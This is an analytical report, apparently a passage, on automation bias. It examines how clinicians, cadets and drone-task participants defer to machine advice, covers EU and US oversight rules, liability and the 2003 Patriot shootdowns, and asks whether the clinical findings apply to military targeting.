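Making a system more accurate does not necessarily reduce uncaught errors in proportion, because people tend to check an accurate system less. If a manufacturer halved the error rate from 10% to 5% and clinicians responded by missing 48% of errors instead of 24%, the rate of uncaught errors would stay at 2.4%.

The calculation also leaves out the errors that clinicians add by overruling correct output. Let e be the machine's error rate, m the share of its errors that the clinician does not catch, and r the share of its correct output that the clinician wrongly overrules. If the clinician replaces every error they catch with the right answer, then:

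Final error rate = em + (1 − e)r

The table assumes that clinicians miss 24% of the machine's errors and wrongly overrule 2% of its correct output. The 2% is only an illustration, because Bogun and colleagues did not report how often physicians rejected correct readings.

| Machine alone | Machine errors not caught | Errors added by the clinician | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
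| 10% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

With these values, checking improves the results as long as the machine is wrong more than about 2.6% of the time. Below that error rate, the clinician adds more errors than they remove. Whether the same clinician is a useful safeguard therefore depends on how accurate the system is.

Some clinicians overrule much more than 2% of correct advice. Goddard's GPs accepted right and wrong advice at almost the same rate, so the assumption that clinicians disagree mainly when the system is wrong was far from true in that experiment. That assumption is more accurate in tasks where people are skilled themselves, such as the bird photograph task that Vaccaro and colleagues described.

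The two kinds of error can also differ in seriousness. Overruling a correct reading of atrial fibrillation may leave a patient without protection against a stroke, while accepting a false one may lead to treatment that causes a bleed. A hospital would need to consider how serious the errors are as well as how often each occurs.

### Rules that rely on the clinician

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training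 and authority.

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an amendment of July 2026 postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that existing safety laws cover. This group includes most medical devices that use AI. For the stand-alone high-risk systems that the Act lists separately, the duties now start on 2 December 2027.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers several of the premises, including that overseers understand the system and are free to disagree with it. Its provision on automation bias is weaker because it relies on awareness, which may change little on its own. The students in the prescribing experiment knew that the alerts could be wrong, yet most still missed the dangers the software had missed. The article also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

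American rules give the clinician a different role. As the opening section mentioned, one of the FDA's four conditions for not treating decision support software as a medical device is that the professional can review the basis for a recommendation. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images or signals, so a program that reads ECGs or mammograms is still a device even if it shows its reasoning clearly. The 2026 guidance is more permissive than the previous version about software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

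The AI Act requires human oversight in addition to accuracy, data quality and risk management, whereas the FDA's guidance treats the clinician's ability to review a recommendation as part of the reason not to regulate the software as a device. The FDA's approach therefore depends more on clinicians actually carrying out the review. The students in the prescribing experiment could all open the drug reference, but they rarely looked up a dangerous medicine that the software had missed. The FDA's condition also helps little with omission errors, because when the software fails to give an alert, the clinician has no recommendation to review.

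*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) examines Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. This rule would not normally apply when a doctor makes the final decision. In December 2023, however, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about a credit-scoring company that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A patient might argue the same about a program whose output a doctor nearly always accepts, though the court was not considering medicine.

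Under official guidance on Article 22, which Holm and colleagues quote, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, so a signature alone would not be enough.

### The criticism that oversight legitimises flawed systems

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer any doubt by pointing to the person who checks the output, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

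Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using it. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Parts of this criticism fit medicine well. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a clinician can satisfy a "human in the loop" requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. The hospitals that used the sepsis model also had clinicians in the loop, but their involvement did not reveal how poorly the model performed.

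Doctors are arguably better placed to oversee algorithms than the officials Green had in mind, because they have long training and a professional duty to the patient, and can usually gather more evidence. This is a fair point about individual patients, but it is much weaker for faults that appear only across thousands of patients.

Defenders of oversight can also point out that imperfect checking is better than none. In Bogun's study, physicians corrected the wrong reading for 290 of the 382 patients, and without them all 382 readings would have stayed wrong. That is a good reason to keep clinicians involved when a system makes many errors. But Green objects to approving a bad system because someone will check it, and the 92 uncorrected readings are a reason to improve the software as well.

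A third response is to improve oversight and measure it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately and to schedule periods when clinicians work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes studying how often clinicians override a system, but warns that the rate is hard to interpret. A rate near zero could mean that nobody is checking, or that the system is nearly always right.

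These proposals include much of what Green asks for, since they require an institution to find out whether its oversight works. Before selling a system, a manufacturer could test clinicians on cases with planted errors and use the share they catch to estimate the remaining error. The estimate would be approximate, because people behave differently when they are being tested. Requiring such tests would also delay some systems that would do more good than harm, so regulators would have to ask for stronger evidence where errors are more dangerous.

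### Who is liable

Courts generally judge negligence by comparing what a doctor did with accepted professional practice, which is still unsettled for AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that using AI is not yet customary and that doctors are not yet negligent if they don't use it. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong AI advice, or for ignoring available information after rejecting correct advice.

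The two risks are probably unequal. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that American law mainly protects doctors who provide standard care, whatever the AI recommended. The legally safest course is then to use AI to confirm a conventional decision. This gives doctors a reason to reject unusual advice even when it is right and to accept conventional advice even when it is wrong, whereas the safeguard assumes they will disagree mainly when the system errs.

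Blame is hard to assign in Holm's example of the junior doctor. By the usual standard, she was negligent if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. But her department told her to use the system, and she had good reason to trust it. Holm and colleagues argue that conscientious clinicians will predictably follow some wrong advice and that most of them will not have been negligent. In England, the patient could sue the hospital trust, either as the doctor's employer or for failing to provide a safe system of care, and possibly the developer. Proving fault is difficult when even the designers cannot explain in ordinary language how the system reached its output.

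One proposed solution is no-fault compensation. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974, and it now pays patients for unexpected treatment injuries without requiring them to prove that anyone made an error. Covering more patients costs more, and critics say that removing blame weakens the incentive to be careful. Supporters expect staff to report mistakes more openly, which would help hospitals learn how many machine errors their clinicians miss.

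*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system produced it. A hospital could also use these records to estimate how often its doctors overrule correct advice.

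## What has been measured in military decision tasks

Armed forces use decision aids that resemble the clinical ones. The American military's Maven Smart System uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite press reports that US Central Command used it extensively in the war against Iran, and that it gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. They also say that behavioural research on automation bias in the military is limited. The experiments described here tested cadets and civilians on simplified tasks, and the evidence from real weapons comes from a few accidents.

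### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to decide from the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds, seeing each aircraft for seven or ten seconds with some features hidden. They gave an answer, received a suggestion, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no suggestion.

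The suggestion came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the researchers described each as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They actually decided at random whether the suggestion was right. This was a planted-error study with a before-and-after design, like Goddard's, but the advice was right only half the time.

The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. The main comparison used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. Like Skitka's students, anyone who followed wrong advice in these rounds had better evidence in front of them.

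When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in about 8% of rounds and civilians in about 18%. These rates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, and their confidence intervals (4 to 12% and 15 to 21%) do not overlap. Both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of all the rounds counted. The researchers call this algorithm aversion.

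The second result is hard to interpret. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals (1,592 rounds for civilians and 516 for cadets) almost exactly match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice. If the totals include rounds in which the AI agreed, a cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

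The same problem would make the 8% and 18% underestimates of the share of right answers that people gave up, because in some rounds the first answer would already have been wrong. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about 11% of their right answers and civilians about 35%. The civilian figure is close to the estimate of about a third for Goddard's GPs.

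#### Why the cadets did better

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, though they accept that their study cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were mostly men at one American institution, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when people had much more contact with AI. The civilians' practice scores were barely better than guessing, even with no time limit and nothing hidden, so some may not have been trying hard. Adjusting for practice scores corrects for this only roughly, because each person had just five practice rounds.

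In the researchers' analysis, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. AI education is therefore a less convincing explanation than general training in careful decision-making or greater effort.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been tested extensively, but the description made no clear difference to the civilians. The cadets' response was sensible given what they had been told, although the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate. Neither group switched significantly more often for an algorithm than for a human analyst. Gaube's experiment with chest X-rays also found that the supposed source of the advice made little difference to how easily people were influenced.

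Officers with years of service might respond differently from cadets. The researchers recommend testing mid-career and senior officers, non-commissioned officers and other branches of the military.

### Knowledge of AI among 9,000 adults

The civilians came from a larger survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used it to study whether people rely on AI more or less as they learn about it. They combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index.

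Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted their first answer about half the time, so they switched in at most about 46% of disagreements. They switched most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. They seem to have thought an unfinished algorithm was better than a half-trained person, but they did not prefer machines in general.

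Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as scores on the index increased. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot have learned when to question it.

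The curve is weaker evidence for this account than it looks. It counts every switch, including those from wrong to right, so a lower rate means less reliance on good advice as well as bad. The researchers also could not assign people a level of knowledge, and those who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways. Few people were near the top of the index, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

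Another result fits the account better. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that went from wrong to right, rather than from right to wrong, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as knowledge of AI increased. If these people had been guessing and had switched indiscriminately, the share would have been about 50%. Those who knew the most about AI therefore seem to have picked out some of the better suggestions, though there can't have been many such people.

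Self-confidence also affected how often people switched. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25% of AI suggestions, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This matches the clinical pattern, in which doctors change the answers they are least sure of.

### A robot's advice on whether to fire

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) presented a memory test as a drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, and had to say which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

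A robot then agreed with the participant's answer in half of the 12 trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Participants did not learn during the test whether any answer was correct.

To get participants to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, and explained that enemies left alive would also kill civilians. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, which suggests that the stakes affected them.

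In the first experiment, students met either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, American adults took part online and saw one of three virtual robots.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
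| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred to the projection as often as to the physical robot. In the second experiment, people changed 67.9% of their answers when an expressive humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine with a text box did.

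According to a summary from UC Merced, Holbrook's university, accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, but the lower figure covers only the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, nearly everyone kept their first answer, so accuracy hardly changed. Over all trials, accuracy would still have fallen substantially, from 72% to about 63% in the first experiment and from 65% to about 53% in the second.

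#### Comparison with the prescribing experiment

The measure is the same as in the clinical experiments, but clinicians usually did better with advice, while these participants did worse. The published percentages for the first experiment are enough to estimate why, assuming that participants' first answers were equally accurate whether the robot then agreed or disagreed.

| | First drone experiment | Goddard's GPs |
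|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 72% | 50% |
| Advice that was right | 50% | 70% |
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | About 72% | About 38% |
| Right answers lost after wrong advice | About 53% | About 34% |
| Net gain | −9 points | +8 points |

The students accepted both kinds of advice more readily than the GPs did, and they also had more right answers to lose. But their accuracy fell mainly because the robot's advice contained no information. At these rates of acceptance, the robot would have to be right about 66% of the time for the students to break even. If it had been right 80% of the time, it would have raised their accuracy by about eight percentage points.

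The experiment therefore shows how readily people defer to a machine when they are unsure, not whether a working targeting aid would do harm. The estimates are also rough. The same calculation for the second experiment implies that people gave up right answers slightly more often than wrong ones (70% against 62%), but Holbrook and colleagues found that people in both experiments were less likely to give up a right answer. Some of the published percentages may cover different sets of trials.

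Much as with the GPs, less confident students were more likely to change their answers. In the first experiment, students who changed their answer after the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept it. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement was no evidence that the answer was right. The accuracy figures do not capture this rise, but a drone operator who becomes more confident in a wrong answer is less likely to check it again before firing.

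#### Whether the participants were biased

Holbrook and colleagues call the behaviour overtrust. They point out that the robot said it could be wrong, and that its frequent disagreement with people might have led them to conclude it was faulty. But the robot also said it was programmed to process this type of image. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task as 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own as 2.9, and those who rated the robot more highly changed their answers more often.

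The number of disagreements was weak evidence of how accurate the robot was. If the robot had been right 90% of the time and its errors were unrelated to the participant's, someone who was right 72% of the time would still have disagreed with it in about four of 12 trials on average, and in six or more about one time in six. Participants who believed the robot was good at the task therefore had little reason to change their minds, but they were mistaken to believe it without evidence.

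Participants in the drone experiments also had no way to verify the advice. The photograph stayed on the screen without the symbol, which had been visible for less than a second, so their only evidence against the robot's advice was their memory. Clinicians in most of the medical experiments could look at the case. The drone experiments had no human adviser, so they cannot show that people would have resisted the same advice from another person.

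The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats. They recommend repeating the study with military, police and emergency medical staff, using more realistic tasks.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Accidents involve real weapons and trained crews, but they cannot show how often crews follow wrong advice, because investigators study the errors that went unnoticed and usually nobody counts the errors that were caught.

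Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The two aircraft carried three crew members in total, all of whom died.

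The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* records that a Patriot battery destroyed it after mistaking it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports a suspected power failure and says the equipment had seemed to the crew to be working.

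The second was an American F/A-18. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), after the Tornado was shot down, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. The batteries stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the system fired once the launchers were ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the F/A-18 instead.

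#### What the investigators blamed

Several investigations followed. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry had found no single cause for the loss of the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of human factors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) later re-examined the cases in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

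| Investigation | Main causes named | Support for automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Air Force board | Criteria for classifying targets, rules of engagement, firing doctrine, training, failed IFF | Weak: the crew were following their rules |
| Defense Science Board | Too much autonomy, poor identification systems, displays and software, sensor data not combined | Indirect: operators had too small a role |
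| US Army board | An officer's failure to stop the F/A-18 engagement after launch | Weak: the board blamed one person's failure to act |
| Hawley | Naive trust in the system, poor preparation of crews, few ways to intervene | Strong, but as one of several causes |
| CSET | Doctrine that favoured automatic operation, training by rote, earlier success | Strong, but rooted in the organisation |

The Tornado incident is the better candidate for automation bias. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. That is a commission error, a category for which they cite Mary Cummings's 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids. But the stricter definition also requires evidence against the machine's output, and the Patriot crew may have had little to check the classification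 against. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system did not respond, and SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board criticised the inability to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

The crew also had reason to fire when in doubt, because waiting could have killed them if the target had been a missile homing in on their radar. They may have judged that risk badly, but a person can fire at an uncertain target in self-defence without trusting the computer too much.

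Automation bias explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. The officer who gave the order believed a false track was real, but had not decided to fire. The immediate human error was forgetting, or not knowing, what the system would do next. Better information about the system's mode might have prevented the launch even if the officer had trusted the radar completely.

The strongest evidence of excessive trust concerns the Army rather than these particular crews. Hawley writes that Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army complacent, and that the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. He had warned about relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and one of the investigators told him that he had predicted everything that later happened to Patriot. The early warning makes his explanation more credible than one invented after the event, although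 he was also defending a long-held position.

A general who asked for Hawley's help described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This is closer to complacency in the strict sense than to a failure to weigh one piece of advice. The Army has since taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to query its classifications, but Hawley says their training is not substantially longer.

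### Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

CSET compared the US Army's Patriot air defence system with the US Navy's Aegis and found that the two services use similar automation differently. Both systems can identify a target, prioritise it and fire without a human command. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On an Aegis ship, several trained sailors help to identify a radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training material warns that the identification equipment may be malfunctioning.

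Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its procedures. The term fits loosely here because, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out, if standing procedures require operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who approved the procedures, not with a bias in the operator. Training operators to be more sceptical would do little good if they were still under orders to leave the system in automatic mode.

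The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse accident in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending. Their mistake was the opposite of the one attributed to the Patriot crews, because accepting the machine's information would have saved the airliner. It is unclear whether they distrusted Aegis or, under extreme stress, misread or overlooked what it displayed.

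The Navy's instructions were also less cautious than the comparison suggests. Under a 1991 training manual, sailors who were short of time and could not get the correct IFF response had to assume the contact was an enemy. A crew following that rule by hand could also have shot down the Tornado.

Two systems and a handful of accidents are too few to show which approach is safer, and the systems faced different threats. Patriot's main targets from 1991 onwards were ballistic missiles, which according to Hawley move too fast for a person to take a direct part in each engagement. The Army preferred automatic operation partly for this reason, but it was a mistake to rely on automatic operation when friendly aircraft were in the same airspace.

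## Whether the clinical findings transfer to weapons

Applying the clinical findings to weapons could mean claiming that operators will sometimes abandon a correct judgement after wrong advice, that they will do so about as often as clinicians, or that advice will correct more of their errors than it causes. There is good evidence for the first claim. Whether the other two hold depends on conditions that differ between a clinic and a battlefield.

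### Direction, size and net gain

The direction of the effect very probably transfers. Clinicians, students in a flight simulator, West Point cadets and people on a simulated drone mission all gave up some right answers after wrong advice. These groups had different training and tasks, so the error does not seem to be peculiar to medicine. Operators can also err when the system is right, as when the crew of the Vincennes misreported what their system had correctly shown.

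The size of the effect varies too widely between experiments for a figure from GPs to be applied to a missile crew. When the advice was wrong, people gave up an estimated 11% of their right answers in the cadet experiment, 34% in Goddard's prescribing experiment and 53% in the first drone experiment. The cadets could see the aircraft they were judging, whereas the drone participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol. The military experiments can't provide a figure for missile crews either, because their tasks were simplified.

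The net gain from advice transfers least, because it depends on how accurate the operators and the advice are. Advice helped Goddard's GPs and hurt the drone participants largely because of the accuracy rates the researchers chose. A net gain also counts every error equally, which makes little sense when one error delays a convoy and another kills a family.

### How targeting differs from treating a patient

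The table compares typical conditions. Both fields vary a great deal, and some hospital decisions are faster and less reversible than some military ones.

| Condition | In most clinical work | In targeting | Overreliance by operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent first judgement | The doctor has often seen the patient before the advice | The software may be what draws attention to the target | Likelier |
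| Evidence the machine lacks | The doctor can examine and question the patient | The operator may see only the sensor data | Likelier, unless there is another source |
| Time | Usually minutes or longer | Seconds in air defence, often hours or days for a planned strike | Likelier in air defence |
| Feedback | Later tests often show who was right | The truth may never come out | Likelier to persist |
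| Known accuracy of advice | Researchers can test it on past patients | It may change with the place and the enemy | Could go either way |
| Deception | Rare | Routine | Less likely if operators expect it |
| Reversibility | Doctors can stop many treatments | Nobody can undo a strike | Less likely if people take more care |
| Who bears the harm | The patient | Civilians, or the crew if they wrongly hold fire | Likelier when the crew is in danger |

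A GP usually meets the patient before opening a diagnostic program, whereas targeting software often searches images that nobody has looked at and shows an analyst the vehicles it has picked out. The analyst then has no earlier judgement to give up, and is more likely to make the weak form of the error, which is never looking for contrary evidence. The closest clinical parallels are the printed ECG reading and the marks on a mammogram. The mammography experiments also suggest a danger in what the software leaves unmarked. An analyst who is used to seeing warnings about schools and hospitals may assume that a building without a warning is neither.

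Operators may also have less independent evidence than doctors. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Delta, the software Ukraine uses to manage its battlefield information. Delta combines data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and reports civilians send through chatbots. Combining sources should make the software more accurate, and the Defense Science Board criticized Patriot partly for not doing this. But once the software has used every source, the operator has no independent evidence to check it against. Designers could reduce this problem by showing what each source indicates on its own, so an operator could see when the radar and the video conflict.

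Time pressure varies more within military work than between it and medicine. A Patriot crew may have seconds, too little time for real verification. Staff planning a strike on a building may have days to consult lawyers and look at other images, so their work is more like a hospital case conference than responding to a cockpit alarm. AI may shrink that difference. In a revised targeting doctrine reviewed by Bloomberg, the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

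Doctors get imperfect feedback, but a biopsy or a patient's return visit often shows whether the doctor or the computer was right. After a strike, the video may show a burning vehicle but not who was inside. Holbrook and colleagues gave their participants no feedback in order to model such decisions, and they point out that staff who prioritise casualties in an emergency face the same difficulty. Their participants also did not know how often the robot was right, so they had to guess how much weight to give its advice.

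Armed forces could give operators such a figure if they tracked their systems' errors, but it is not clear that they all do. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this may be partly because nobody had planned the monitoring yet.

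The biggest difference is probably that an enemy army tries to fool the software, which a tumour does not do. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare among the ways to distort what an AI system observes. Most planted-error studies use random errors, but an enemy can cause many errors at once, on the day of an attack, after the system has been right for months and its operators have learned to trust it. If a decoy tank also fools a person looking at the same picture, the human check adds nothing. However, soldiers expect deception, and an operator who has trained against decoys may be harder to mislead than a radiologist who has rarely seen the software fail.

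High stakes can also either reduce overreliance or increase it. The thought of killing civilians seems to have made people in the drone experiments more careful. A crew under attack has more incentive to fire, because its members may die if they wrongly hold fire, while strangers die if they wrongly shoot. Someone reviewing video far from the front for a planned strike is in no such danger and can usually wait. Overreliance is therefore most likely in close air defence and least likely in slow, deliberate targeting where staff have separate sources of information and are allowed to say no.

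### An example with few hostile vehicles

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and ten of them are hostile. A system correctly classifies 90% of the hostile vehicles and 90% of the civilian ones.

| | Hostile | Civilian | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as hostile | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Suppose that the operators, working alone, would have recognised all 99 of the wrongly flagged vehicles as civilian. If they deferred to the system a third of the time, which is about the rate estimated for Goddard's GPs, they would misidentify about 33 civilian vehicles, more than three times the number of hostile vehicles in the area. A commander may still ask for more evidence before attacking a misidentified vehicle, or decide that the risk to bystanders is too great.

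There are so many false alarms because the base rate is low, meaning that few of the vehicles are hostile. The system flags 99 of the 990 civilian vehicles (10%) and nine of the ten hostile ones (90%), so only 8% of its 108 flags are right. An operator who hears that the system is "90% accurate" could easily assume that a flagged vehicle is 90% likely to be hostile. That would be true if half of the vehicles were hostile, because the system would then flag 450 hostile vehicles and 50 civilian ones.

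The base rate also changes what an operator should do about a disagreement. If the system flags a vehicle as hostile and an equally accurate operator, whose errors are unrelated to the system's, thinks it is civilian, the two opinions cancel out. The chance that the vehicle is hostile is then the base rate, which is 50% if half of all vehicles are hostile but 1% if ten in 1,000 are. At 1%, giving way to the flag would be a bad mistake, even though the system is as accurate as the operator.

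Experiments can hide this problem. In the drone experiments, half of the symbols marked enemies, so "enemy" was much more likely to be correct than it would be on most roads.

Low base rates are common in medicine. Breast screening clinics can manage them because a recall leads to more tests, and doctors treat only the women whose tests confirm cancer. Targeting staff can also check a flag when they have time and another source of evidence. Without that check, a flag that is right 8% of the time goes directly to the person deciding whether to shoot.

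### Whether decision aids can spare civilians

Operators also make mistakes without software, so the 33 vehicles are only part of the calculation. American drone strikes have killed many civilians, according to Holbrook and colleagues, who presume that most of these deaths were unintended and that human cognitive biases contributed to them. They accept that AI advice may save lives where AI outperforms people. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists precise operations that minimise harm to civilians among the benefits of AI, but it is a policy order and offers no evidence for this.

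The vehicle example shows how the benefit could arise. Suppose that the operators, like the system, are right 90% of the time on each kind of vehicle and that their errors are unrelated to the system's.

| How operators use the system | Civilian vehicles misidentified | Hostile vehicles identified |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 99 | 9 |
| They give way in a third of all disagreements | 99 | 9 |
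| They treat a vehicle as hostile only if both agree | 10 | 8 |
| As above, but they give way to a third of the flags they doubt | 40 | 8 |

Operators who defer to the system both when it flags a vehicle as hostile and when it clears one gain nothing, because it is no more accurate than they are. Operators who use it as a second opinion before treating a vehicle as hostile misidentify about 90% fewer civilian vehicles, but miss roughly one more hostile one. Even if they sometimes defer to a hostile flag, they still do much better than they would alone. The supporters' case is therefore strong when people use the system to rule out targets, but weaker when the system proposes targets and people tend to approve them. It also depends on the operator's and the system's errors being unrelated, which is doubtful if both work from the same blurred image. One missed vehicle can also outweigh these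 gains, for example if it is carrying a bomb towards a crowded checkpoint.

Critics doubt that the person's judgement stays independent for long. A decision is nominal when someone formally approves a strike but the machine's output determines the result. In the UN News article *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that human judgement is shrinking as AI shortens the time between identifying a target and striking it. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, fears that commanders will come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions people must make.

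The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also objects on ethical grounds. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, has described a "fundamental ethical concern" about algorithms determining life-and-death decisions, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*. The ICRC also worries that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, whom the law protects, from those still fighting. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that the ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous if, once someone activates it, it selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. A system that only analyses intelligence does not necessarily qualify. But the ethical concern extends to such a system if its users approve whatever it recommends,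 because the algorithm then determines who dies.

Participants in the experiments did not give up their judgement completely. Even in the first drone experiment, where they could not check anything, they kept about 42% of their answers when the robot disagreed. But the experiments cannot show how an operator behaves at the end of a long shift, after approving several hundred sound recommendations in a row. Armed forces could find out by planting errors in exercises and counting how many the operators catch, much as hospitals could.

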